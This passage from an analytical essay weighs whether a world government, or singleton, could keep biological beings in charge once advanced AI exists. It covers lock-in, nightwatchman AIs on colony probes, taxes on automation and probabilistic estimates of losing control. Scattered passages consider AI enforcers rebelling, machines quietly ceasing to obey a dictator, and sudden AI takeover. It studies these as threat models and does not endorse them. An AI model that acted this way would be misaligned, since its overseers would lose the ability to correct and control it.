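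They would have good reason to do both. In the earlier dispute over 100 star systems, each side lost the equivalent of ten systems if they fought. A power with an even chance of winning today therefore expects 40 systems from a war. If it waits until its chance has fallen to 5%, it expects to lose more than it gains by fighting, so its rival can demand all 100 systems. It is better off fighting now unless the leader can make a binding promise to share later. An embargo might also work while the leader still depended on others. No country today can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson suggests that suddenly ending trade might cut every country's output to a third for a while.

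### Whether it would form in time

Even if a singleton is certain to form, it could form too late to keep biological beings in charge. If machines already make all the decisions in every major power, uniting those powers would not by itself restore biological control. The new singleton could restore it only if the machines agreed.

Most of the forecasts have a singleton forming slowly compared with the changes AI might bring. Suppose a singleton has a 50% chance of forming within 150 years, the middle of Wendt's range, and the chance is the same each year until it forms. In the growth model, a control cost of 10% could lead a government to abandon biological control after about 81 years if growth is 5% a year, or after four years if growth is 100%. The chance that a singleton forms before then is about 31% with 5% growth and below 2% with 100% growth. The forecasts based on archaeology and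 the sizes of states give even later dates.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world will have to deal with some of the challenges of advanced AI much faster than human institutions are designed to act, and that some of them will arrive before aligned superintelligence exists to help. Gradual unification through trade and institutions seems especially likely to come too late.

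A decisive lead in AI could produce a singleton fast enough, but it would do so just when biological control is hardest to keep. Whoever waits least for biological decision-makers has an advantage in the race. A country with a one-year lead on a one-year project can let its assembly make the few largest decisions and still stay ahead. In the earlier example, this made a project take 10% longer, which would use up about five weeks of the lead. Having people approve one step in a hundred would make the project take 11 years, so the country would lose its lead. A country that is only a month ahead would lose its lead either way.

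Assadi notes that the entity able to take over the world could also be an AI system acting against its creators' wishes. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a friendly superintelligence that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. People might live very well under it without ever being able to overrule it. By contrast, biological beings would stay in control if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI, which Davidson considers a real possibility.

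### The dangers of trying to create one

Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force is harmful and risky when other powers are strong enough to resist. The attempt could start the kind of war that a singleton is supposed to prevent. Resistance also makes success less likely, and Bostrom expects more resistance if people conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. Less violent methods also have drawbacks. Davidson points out that if the United States cut off other democracies in order to dominate them, it would make everyone, including itself, poorer for a time and violate values many Americans hold.

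Forming a singleton could turn out worse than failing to form one. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and its reformers can point to places that are doing better. None of this is possible in a bad singleton. But Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous, for example when a power that already has a large lead would fight to keep it.

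Suppose an attempt to unite the world by force has a 40% chance of success, and half of the singletons created this way would keep biological beings in charge. Suppose also that a failed attempt would leave biological beings no chance of staying in charge. The attempt then gives them a 20% chance. If treaties, delegation and defence together give them a better chance, a government that wants to keep biological beings in charge should not make the attempt, even if it ignores the deaths the war would cause.

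## Whether a singleton would last and keep biological beings in charge

A singleton would protect biological beings only while it lasted, and only if it left them in charge. Large states have usually broken up. The Mongol Empire, which Genghis Khan founded in 1206, had split into four states before the end of the century. But every large state so far has had neighbours who could invade it, arm its rebels or take in its exiles. A singleton would have none, so it would probably be less fragile than past empires. Bostrom thinks that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging.

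### How totalitarian governments have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan has considered whether a totalitarian government, which tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives, could rule the world indefinitely. In extracts from his work published by Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move China towards a market economy.

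Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky. A totalitarian state can outlive its founder only if the next leader is also a believer. While it has freer neighbours, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may destroy their belief. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because no foreign army could defeat it and its officials could not visit a better-run country. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes the technologies he has in mind, which include better surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lifespans.

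In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admits this is partly guesswork. Because the figure combines the chance of such a government forming with the chance of it lasting, he must think the chance of it lasting once formed is higher than 5%. If he gave it a 20% chance of forming, for example, he would have to give it a 25% chance of lasting.

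Much of this reasoning also applies to a benign singleton. A government that kept biological beings in charge could abandon that policy under a later leader who no longer believed in it, as happened with communism in the Soviet Union. A singleton has no rivals, so that leader would not see an automated neighbour getting richer. But people can work out the advantages of automation without an example, and a democracy lets its future leaders disagree with its present ones.

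### How machines could make a government permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could almost completely solve the problem of succession. They think it would let a society fix its institutions or values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years, which is called lock-in.

The founders would first store a detailed description of their goals in many places. Computers would regularly compare the copies and correct any that differed from the majority. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a one in a million chance of an error at a particular point between two checks. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have an error there, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 10^17.

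A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous, so the founders might also store scans of their brains. The machines could run the scans and ask what the founders had meant. AGI systems would do the work of officials and police. They would not age, and replacements could start as exact copies, so no successor would bring different values. Assadi adds that if the systems' goals drifted anyway, it might be possible to reset the systems to an earlier state.

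Preserving the text is easier than ensuring that machines keep applying it in the same way as circumstances change. The US Constitution has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" in the same words since 1868, but the Supreme Court permitted racially segregated schools until 1954. The brain scans would help only with questions that the founders could understand.

Lock-in can also conflict with biological control. If the founders fix all of the civilization's main goals, later biological beings cannot change them and are no longer in charge. To avoid this, the founders would have to fix a procedure instead, such as letting an assembly of biological members decide everything except whether to give up its own powers. Someone would still have to judge whether a member with half her brain replaced by electronics was biological, or whether an assembly that had taken the machines' advice for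 10,000 years was still making decisions. Unless the assembly kept the right to settle such questions itself, the machines would decide who ruled.

### How low the failure rate would have to be

If a singleton has a chance *r* of ending in each century, its chance of lasting *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. At a failure rate of 1% a century, the chance of lasting a million years (10,000 centuries) is about e^(−100), or less than one in 10^43. An even chance of lasting that long requires a failure rate of about ln 2/10,000, or 0.007% a century.

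| Chance of ending in any century | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.007% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

No human institution has come close to a failure rate as low as 0.007% a century. The Catholic Church is one of the most durable, at nearly 2,000 years. An institution with an even chance of lasting 2,000 years has a failure rate of about 3.4% a century, which is almost 500 times too high.

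However, the calculation assumes that the rate is known and constant. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1% a century and a 10% chance that lock-in works and the rate is 0.0001%. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 10%, nearly all of it from the possibility that lock-in works. For very long periods, a forecast therefore depends mostly on how likely we think it is that someone can make a government almost perfectly stable, and hardly at all on how often ordinary governments fall.

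The failure rate could also fall as the singleton learned to protect itself. If the chance of failure was 1% in the first century and halved each century after that, the chances would add up to only 2%, and the singleton would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. If the chance fell more slowly, to a half of 1% in the second century, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the singleton would still have about a 91% chance of lasting a million years.

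Biological control has its own failure rate, which adds to that of the singleton. A singleton that broke up might form again, but machines that had taken over might never give power back. If a singleton breaks up every 10,000 years on average and takes 500 years to re-form, it exists about 95% of the time. But if biological control has a 90% chance of surviving each 500-year gap, its chance of surviving all the gaps in a million years is about 0.005%.

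### Governing across light years

Distance would cause little trouble for a government confined to the solar system, where a message takes about four hours to get from Earth to Neptune. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from there. Across the galaxy, the wait would be about 200,000 years. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, examines how such physical limits would restrict a state's authority in other star systems. He also considers legal limits, such as the Outer Space Treaty's restrictions on territorial expansion. A singleton could change the treaty, but its messages to other stars would still take years to arrive.

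Governments have ruled through long delays in communication before. Getting an answer from Madrid to a question from Manila could take two years, but Spain held the Philippines for more than 300 years by leaving most decisions to local officials. Officials in its American colonies used the formula "I obey but do not comply" to set aside unsuitable orders.

How much changes during the delay matters more than how long it lasts. In eight and a half years, a colony's resources would grow by about 53% at 5% a year, but almost 5,000-fold at 100%. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares a cosmic government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery, in which case citizens might as well protect themselves.

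Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that central control could work for a while. While the home system is growing or innovating quickly, it can send a richer and more advanced force after colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows, the rebels have the same technology as their pursuers, and those on the frontier keep moving further away. The end of growth therefore eases one threat to biological control, because faster rivals stop increasing their lead, but worsens another, because the centre can no longer overpower runaway colonists.

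A singleton would need enforcers who travelled with the colonists. Bostrom suggests giving every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to its descendants. Safety standards would rise as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could also postpone settlement until it had the technology to do this.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a similar proposal in more detail. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, that stayed more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would let people govern themselves but stop them from seizing others' resources, causing suffering on an enormous scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. No probe could leave the colony without another nightwatchman on board.

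The same machine could enforce biological control, but it would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a singleton has a million colonies, and a single escape would eventually start a competition that the singleton could not stop. To keep the total risk at 0.007% per century, each colony's risk could be no more than about seven in 100 billion per century.

Using the same nightwatchman everywhere would expose every colony to the same fault. Using different designs would prevent that but increase the chance that at least one was faulty. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, one design gives a 1% chance that all the colonies are unprotected, while ten designs give almost a 10% chance that some are. Forethought recognizes this trade-off. Diversity is less helpful than usual when one escaped colony can ruin everything.

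Changing the rules would also be very slow. Forethought suggests that everyone might vote on a new prohibition, but if the votes were counted at the centre of the galaxy, about 100,000 years would pass between the first ballots and the announcement at the edge. Biological beings could still control their own star systems, but they would have almost no control over the nightwatchman's rules, because nobody alive when a vote began would be likely to see it take effect.

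### A government that forbids expansion

A singleton could avoid these problems by staying small. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that many governments would want to. He expects that within a few centuries a strong world government will manage matters such as economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this by multiplying without limit, adopting different values or outcompeting the industries at home. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. Because a single uncontrolled colony could eventually cancel the success of all the others, Hanson thinks the authorities would be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

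They might also fear war. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford discusses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that expanding into space would pose unacceptable risks to civilization, including wars between planets that could destroy it.

How hard a ban is to enforce depends on how small a useful ship can be. A thousand-tonne ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about 70% of the energy humanity uses in a year, so nobody could launch one secretly today. But Hanson's seeds might be as small as a grain of pollen. A one-gram seed at the same speed has about 125,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity a dozen American homes use in a year. If such a small object could start a colony, the government would have to watch almost everyone for as long as the ban lasted.

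In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that advanced civilizations would stay small even without a ban on expansion. He compares an "empire-state", which spreads without limit, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. Beyond a certain size, delays and noise in communication make a civilization less efficient. A city-state could fetch resources from nearby systems instead of settling them, and it would not soon run out of energy. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into usable energy by fusion, and Ćirković estimates that a civilization could get at least ten times as much from the gravity of a dead star.

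He also thinks a city-state would be easier to keep free, because an empire needs large forces for conquest and settlement, and its rulers can turn these against their own citizens. He notes as historical support that there have been countless city-states but only about two dozen empires. That count is weak evidence of which form lasts longer or governs more people, and he calls the historical arguments his weakest.

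His main argument doesn't carry over well to biological control. He assumes that advanced civilizations are postbiological and have therefore lost the drives to reproduce and fill every available space. A civilization with biological beings in charge might keep those drives. His point about delay may also be weaker for biological beings. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person has time for 8,500 years of human thought while it waits for an answer from the nearest star. A biological assembly would experience only eight and a half years, so it could govern at a distance more easily, at least as long as its machines don't act on their own in the meantime.

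A compact singleton could thus govern itself far more easily than a galactic one. But it would have to give up most of the territory it could reach, and would be at a great disadvantage if it met an expanding civilization. Hanson notes that a government with more immediate concerns may not worry about a danger perhaps a billion years away.

### Affording control and choosing it

A stable singleton can certainly tolerate the slower growth that comes with biological control. Suppose it would grow at 5% a year under full automation and at 4.5% with biological beings in charge, which is 10% slower. Multiplying its resources by 10^20 would then take about 1,023 years instead of about 921, a delay of about a century. In competition with a fully automated rival, the same slowdown would have reduced its odds of winning a hundredfold.

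But a government that can keep biological beings in charge may not want to. The rulers might decide that machines make better decisions, or grow tired of making decisions themselves. They might upload their minds, as Dick expected many people to do without pressure from rivals. A singleton of happy uploads that handed every decision to machines could fully satisfy even Bostrom.

Competition also occurs within a singleton. Provinces compete for people and investment, companies for customers, and political factions for office. A province that replaces its officials with machines may grow faster than the others and use its wealth to demand more influence over the central government. Selection would then favour automation within the singleton as it would between independent states.

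Bostrom recognized this danger and argued that a stable singleton would need to regulate its internal affairs so that nobody could challenge its constitution. He gives three reasons why a free market would not be enough to protect less efficient agents:

- More efficient agents might rob them, either openly or by persuading the government to pass unfair laws.
- The protected agents' values might change, or their descendants might have different ones. Unless just as many converted in the other direction, the protected group would shrink.
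- Many people might want the protected way of life to survive but leave others to pay for it, because no single contribution would make a noticeable difference.

All three apply to biological control. An automated company can lobby for exemptions, a town governed by biological beings can vote to automate, and every citizen can hope that some other town will stay under biological control.

### Bans and taxes

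Bostrom preferred taxing the outsourcing of mental work to specialized modules over banning it, with the money used to subsidize the agents worth protecting. He thought a ban would be wasteful because outsourcing would be the most efficient way to do many jobs, whereas a tax would let it continue where it was most productive. He also saw no need to protect these agents everywhere. Efficient agents without inner lives could be harmless and even useful, as other species are to humans, provided they did not take over the protected agents' territory. He accepted that an outright ban might be necessary for the most dangerous types.

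Suppose a singleton governs an economy with two sectors of equal size. Machines make all the decisions in one, which grows at 5% a year. Biological beings keep control of the other, which grows at 4.5%. If the singleton does nothing, the automated sector will make up about 62% of the economy after a century and more than 99% after a thousand years.

The government can prevent this by taking 0.25% of the automated sector's resources each year and giving them to the other sector. The automated sector's growth falls to 4.75%, and because the sectors are the same size, the other's rises to 4.75%. The two sectors then stay the same size.

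The policy slows growth because it stops resources from accumulating where they would grow fastest. Compared with what it would have been without the transfer, the whole economy is about 3% smaller after a century and about one-sixth the size after a thousand years. A singleton can accept this indefinitely because it has no rivals, but a country with a rival growing at 5% could not.

A smaller protected sector requires a smaller tax. If its share of the economy is *p*, the government can keep that share constant by taking 0.5*p*% of the other sector's resources each year. Protecting 1% of the economy would require an annual tax of 0.005%.

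But biological beings could hardly stay in charge of a civilization if they controlled 1% of its resources, unless loyal machines held most of the rest. If the owners of the automated sector could fight, and needed three times the defenders' resources to win, the protected sector would have to hold at least a quarter of the total, and the tax would be about 0.125%. The government could also require the automated sector to obey biological authorities on the most important questions, so the size of the protected sector would matter less.

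### What the enforcer must be able to see

A subsidy for biological control would reward companies that only pretended to have it. A company that secretly let machines make its decisions could grow at 5%, collect another 0.25% in subsidies and avoid the tax. At 5.25% growth, it would double in size relative to honest competitors in about 139 years, or in seven years if all growth rates were twenty times as high.

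To catch such a company, inspectors would need to know who made its decisions, and signatures and meeting minutes would not be enough to show this. Inspectors could, without warning, ask directors to explain or reverse a decision, and then check whether the machines obeyed. They would need access to the company's computers, since a hidden program could ignore the new order.

Other threats would require wider surveillance. Forethought expects that a nightwatchman would have to monitor new superintelligent systems and industrial growth, and that it or a trusted delegate would have to be able to check what people were using computing power for. The nightwatchman might need to watch every large industrial facility in a star system. It would also have to detect any attempt to blind or disable it.

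A singleton would at least have more time than a group of equal powers to respond to a fast-growing challenger. A province with 1% of all resources that outgrew the rest by 10% a year would need about 46 years to become as large as everyone else combined. With the same growth advantage, a cheat among equal powers would need only seven years to win a two-to-one lead. But insiders can seize a government without outgrowing anyone, so a singleton's most dangerous challengers may well be the people who command its inspectors. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that members of their own regimes had removed about two thirds of them.

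### Whether the enforcers would obey

Biological inspectors could not keep up with machines that think a thousand times as fast, so the singleton would need fast AI to enforce its rules. This AI would have to be stronger than any province or company, and it would probably also be stronger than the assembly it served. The assembly would therefore still depend on loyal machines, but that dependence would be concentrated in one system, and no outside power could rescue the assembly if the system rebelled.

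A singleton has the advantage of being able to replace its machines slowly. In the earlier example, a one in 10,000 chance of irreversible disloyalty in each monthly generation of machines added up to about 70% over a thousand years. A singleton could forbid such rapid changes and replace its enforcers once a century, after long testing. Even if testing did not lower the risk per generation, the total risk over a thousand years would fall to about 0.1%. Over a million years it would still be about 63%, so the assembly would also need to make each replacement safer than the last or stop replacing its enforcers.

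Independent powers would find this hard to copy, because a power that used century-old enforcers might be defenceless against a rival with new ones. But the singleton would have to stop its own citizens from building anything its old enforcers could not handle, which might mean restricting research for as long as it used them.

### Rule by one person

The inspectors and enforcers might answer to a single dictator. That would still count as biological control if the dictator were a biological being.

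Biological control would be precarious under a dictator. If he received all his information from machines, he might not notice that they had stopped obeying him. He could also end biological control on his own by uploading his mind or leaving his powers to a machine. An assembly of a thousand members could do the same only if hundreds of them agreed.

Assadi suggests that indefinite life extension might solve the problem of succession, because leaders could stay in office without ageing. They could still die from other causes. With a 0.05% risk of death each year, which is typical of young adults in some of the safest countries, a dictator would have an even chance of living about 1,400 years. Good protection might make this several times longer, but a dictatorship that lasted a million years would almost certainly need successors.

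### The danger of a bad singleton

Keeping biological beings in charge does little good for people who live under a cruel dictator. Bostrom says a major risk of creating a singleton is that it could turn out bad. If its government goes bad, the whole civilization does too, and no outside society can correct it.

*Stable totalitarianism* ranks the risk of a lasting totalitarian regime somewhat below the most urgent problems because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But creating a singleton to protect biological control would complete the hardest of these steps in advance, because a future tyrant would only have to take over a government that already ruled everyone. Caplan similarly warns that using world government to deal with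 global risks may lead to a greater risk.

Competition can also do permanent damage. It might leave biological beings with a few defended star systems or with nothing, while machines they did not choose use everything else. Suppose a future with a good singleton is worth 100 and the result of unrestrained competition is worth 20. If a bad singleton is worth nothing, creating a singleton is better if it has more than a 20% chance of being good. If a bad singleton is cruel enough to be worth −100, the chance has to be above 60%.

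These values are only illustrations, but they show why the two sides can disagree even if they make the same forecasts. Someone who mainly fears that nobody will enjoy the galaxy's resources will accept a fairly risky singleton, while someone who mainly fears permanent oppression will not, because the technology that could keep a good singleton stable for a million years would also keep a bad one stable.

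Some safeguards might improve the odds. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies so that people could compare them and learn from the better ones. Forethought proposes that people settle the nightwatchmen's final rules only after careful reflection, and that the machines might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

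A singleton that only prevented full automation would give a tyrant fewer ready-made institutions to use. But it would still need enforcers that could defeat any province, and whoever gained control of them could order them to enforce something else. The founders could make the enforcers refuse all new orders, but then no later assembly could correct a mistake in the original ones.

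## Combining the tests into an estimate

To estimate the probability that biological beings stay in charge, someone can combine their rough opinions about how likely a singleton is to form, how well treaties would hold and how strong defence would be. The estimate is no more reliable than those opinions, but making it can show which of them matter most and whether they are consistent.

### Assadi's lower bound

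Assadi argues that competition will shape the future unless a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage stops it. If so, the chance of an evolutionary future, one that almost no one would have chosen, can't be lower than the chance that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

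Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that coordination also fails if none does, and a 60% chance that defence is too weak if both are missing. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21. These inputs are only illustrations, and others give very different bounds, such as 0.73 if all three are 90% and 0.001 if all three are 10%.

The figure is a lower bound because a world government, a treaty or a strong defence could exist and still fail to prevent an evolutionary future. If that happened in a fifth of the remaining cases, the total would be 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.2, or about 0.37. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi put his own lower bound at about one tenth, though he called the multiplication "kind of goofy". When the host said he had expected a higher number, Assadi replied that people who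 see an evolutionary future as the default may think a world government would "mess up", a view he found plausible.

Assadi wanted to show that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. The arithmetic alone requires less confidence. If someone is about 78% sure of each safeguard, even assuming the earlier ones have failed, the bound falls below 1%, because 0.215³ is about 0.01. But a low bound doesn't make the probability itself low, so to dismiss the possibility, that person would also have to be confident that the safeguards would work.

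Public forecasts show how uncertain even the chance of a world government is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate for *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) was 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%, when 54 people had taken part, and 33% when 59 had. Another Metaculus question, *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?*, drew 145 forecasters, who gave it 6%. If the other two inputs stay at 0.7 and 0.6, forecasts of 50%, 33% and 6% put the bound at 0.21, 0.28 and 0.39. The questions differ in what they count as unification and how long they allow for it, so the forecasters may disagree less than it appears. Jebari and Adler, who also count loose unions, think unification is likely if humanity avoids extinction.

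### From an unchosen future to lost control

Biological beings could still stay in charge in an evolutionary future if their control didn't slow growth, or if they delegated to machines that competed successfully for them. An estimate of the chance that they lose control through competition must therefore include the chances that control slows growth and that delegation fails. Suppose the chance that control slows growth is 0.8 when all three safeguards are missing, and the chance that delegation then fails is 0.5. The estimate falls from 0.21 to 0.21 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.084.

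Unlike Assadi's product, this estimate is not a lower bound on all loss of control. He assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable without the three safeguards, whereas a civilization could meet all five conditions and still keep control. A control cost of 0.1% slows growth, but in the earlier model with limited growth it only reduces a group's share from 50% to 49%. If half of the civilizations that met all five conditions kept control because the cost was so small, the chance of losing it through competition would be 0.042.

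The estimate also covers only loss of control through competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this with the older scenario of AI systems suddenly seizing power, and describes the forecasts of gradual loss as rather unlikely. A sudden takeover wouldn't require any rivalry between civilizations, and biological beings might also hand over power willingly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a sudden takeover, an 8.4% chance of loss through competition if that doesn't happen, and a 10% chance of a willing handover if neither does. The total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.916 × 0.9, or about 26%, and competition accounts for less than a third of it.

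Adding conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. The AI researcher Yudkowsky gives a failed forecast as an example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method would have given him 25%, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that people forget to update later stages on success in earlier ones, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Avoiding extreme probabilities lets them make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

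The same thing could happen to the estimate of 0.084. One could split "control slows growth" into three claims: that biological beings decide more slowly, that work has to wait for them, and that rivals avoid the wait. At 0.8 each, these multiply to 0.51, and the estimate falls to 0.054 without any new evidence. Multiplying stages is still reasonable when each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. One reply to Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

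### How many biologically governed civilizations are singletons

The claim that only a singleton could keep biological beings in charge is about every civilization, so it needs a different calculation. If 40% of civilizations become singletons and 20% of those keep biological control, they make up 8% of all civilizations. If 5% of the other civilizations also keep it, they add another 3%. Singletons would then make up 8% out of 11%, or 73%, of the civilizations governed by biological beings.

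In general, if a share *s* of civilizations become singletons, a share *a* of singletons keep biological control and a share *b* of the others do, the singletons' share is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

This share reaches 100% only if *b* is zero or every civilization becomes a singleton. Even if every singleton kept biological control, the share would be 0.4 of 0.43, or 93%. With the original values of *s* and *a*, it reaches 99% only if no more than about one in 740 non-singleton civilizations keeps control.

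The share of biologically governed civilizations that are singletons doesn't measure how much being a singleton helps. In the example, a singleton is four times as likely as another civilization to keep biological control. If only 5% of civilizations became singletons, that ratio would stay the same, but singletons would make up just 17% of the biologically governed civilizations. Becoming a singleton also might not cause the difference. Slow progress in AI could give a civilization time to unite and also make its machines easier to control.

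The 5% is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of loss through competition. With the same illustrative inputs, a civilization without a world government has a 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.168 chance of losing biological control through competition. If it also faces every danger that leaves only 20% of singletons under biological control, its chance of keeping that control is 0.832 × 0.2, or about 17% rather than 5%. Singletons would then make up only 44% of the biologically governed civilizations. For the figure to be 5%, competition would have to end biological control in three quarters of the other civilizations, instead of a sixth.

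### Uncertainty that all civilizations share

A 5% chance of keeping biological control can mean that one in 20 independent civilizations keeps it. It can also mean that we give a 5% chance to a theory on which all of them can keep it, and a 95% chance to a theory on which none can. On the first reading, at least one of 1,000 such civilizations would almost certainly succeed, which would make the claim about singletons false. On the second reading, the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

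*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. In its example, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine unknown factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and is practically never empty. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. All the stars share the same factors, so if a few of the factors are very low, life is rare everywhere.

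Whether independent powers can keep biological beings in charge probably depends partly on facts they all share, such as how hard it is to make machines loyal. It may also depend on local accidents, such as how far away the nearest rival is. A single percentage doesn't show how much of our uncertainty comes from each.

### Mistakes in choosing the inputs

Linked events are easy to mistake for independent ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which a government gains by breaking an agreement on AI only if its chance of winning the race that follows is above 74%. Strong defence makes victory less likely, so it also makes agreements easier to keep. Governments' failure to agree is therefore some evidence that defence is weak.

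Suppose there is an even chance that technology favours defence. If it does, coordination fails with probability 0.5 and defence is too weak with probability 0.3. If it doesn't, both probabilities are 0.9. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6, as in the first example, but the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.48 instead of 0.42, which raises Assadi's bound from 0.21 to 0.24. The formula accounts for this link only if its user estimates how likely weak defence is given that coordination has failed.

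Another mistake is to count the same loose alliance as a singleton in one step and as coordination in another. In the first example, independent powers coordinate successfully in 30% of the cases without a world government, or 15% of all cases. Many of these would be singletons under Bostrom's broad definition. If all of them were, the chance of no singleton would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the chance of no successful coordination in the remaining cases would rise from 0.7 to 1. The bound would still be 0.35 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.21. Keeping the 0.7 would count the same alliances twice and wrongly lower the bound to 0.147.

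Changing the definition of a singleton can affect the singletons' share even more. If the 3% of civilizations that kept biological control without a singleton were all alliances, counting alliances as singletons would raise the share from 73% to 100%.

Another mistake is to ignore how long a safeguard has to last. Assadi notes that even a million-year world government would last only a tiny fraction of the time before Earth stops supporting life. If half of all world governments would eventually collapse and let competition resume, the chance of having no lasting one is 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the bound rises to 0.315. An evolutionary future might also end, so Assadi thinks the calculation should count only irreversible evolutionary futures.

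Finally, Assadi's bound of 0.21 is about humanity, so it doesn't mean that 21% of civilizations have an evolutionary future. Other species may find it easier or harder to cooperate, and we don't yet know how humanity's own test will turn out. Assadi also leaves out later meetings with civilizations from other planets. If each meeting independently had a 21% chance of leading to an evolutionary future, the chance that at least one of ten meetings would do so is just over 90%.

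### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their illustrative values. The ranges are rough judgements, except for the 94% chance of no world government and the matching 6% for singletons, which come from the Metaculus forecast for 2100.

| Input | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of losing control through competition (8.4% in the example)** | | |
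| Delegation fails | 10% to 90% | 1.7% to 15% |
| No world government | 30% to 94% | 5% to 16% |
| No strong defensive advantage | 30% to 90% | 4% to 13% |
| Biological control slows growth | 20% to 95% | 2% to 10% |
| No strong coordination | 40% to 90% | 5% to 11% |
| **Singletons' share of biologically governed civilizations (73% in the example)** | | |
| Other civilizations that keep control | 0.1% to 50% | 99% down to 21% |
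| Civilizations that become singletons | 6% to 70% | 20% to 90% |
| Singletons that keep control | 5% to 80% | 40% to 91% |

The estimated chance of loss depends most on delegation because delegation has the widest range of plausible values. Nobody knows whether loyal AI can be as capable as its rivals over the long run, so estimates of 10% and 90% are both defensible. The singletons' share depends most on how many other civilizations keep control, and we have no data on that.

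A table like this makes the results look more certain than they are. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, object to changing one input at a time because it leaves most combinations untested. They picture three inputs as the dimensions of a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere would fill a quarter of 1% of the space, and with the five inputs for loss through competition, it would fill about 16%.

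The chance of losing control through competition is 0.07% if all five inputs are at the low end of their ranges and 65% if all are at the high end. Saltelli and colleagues warn that when an honest analysis gives a range this wide, modellers may be tempted to adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the answer looks better.
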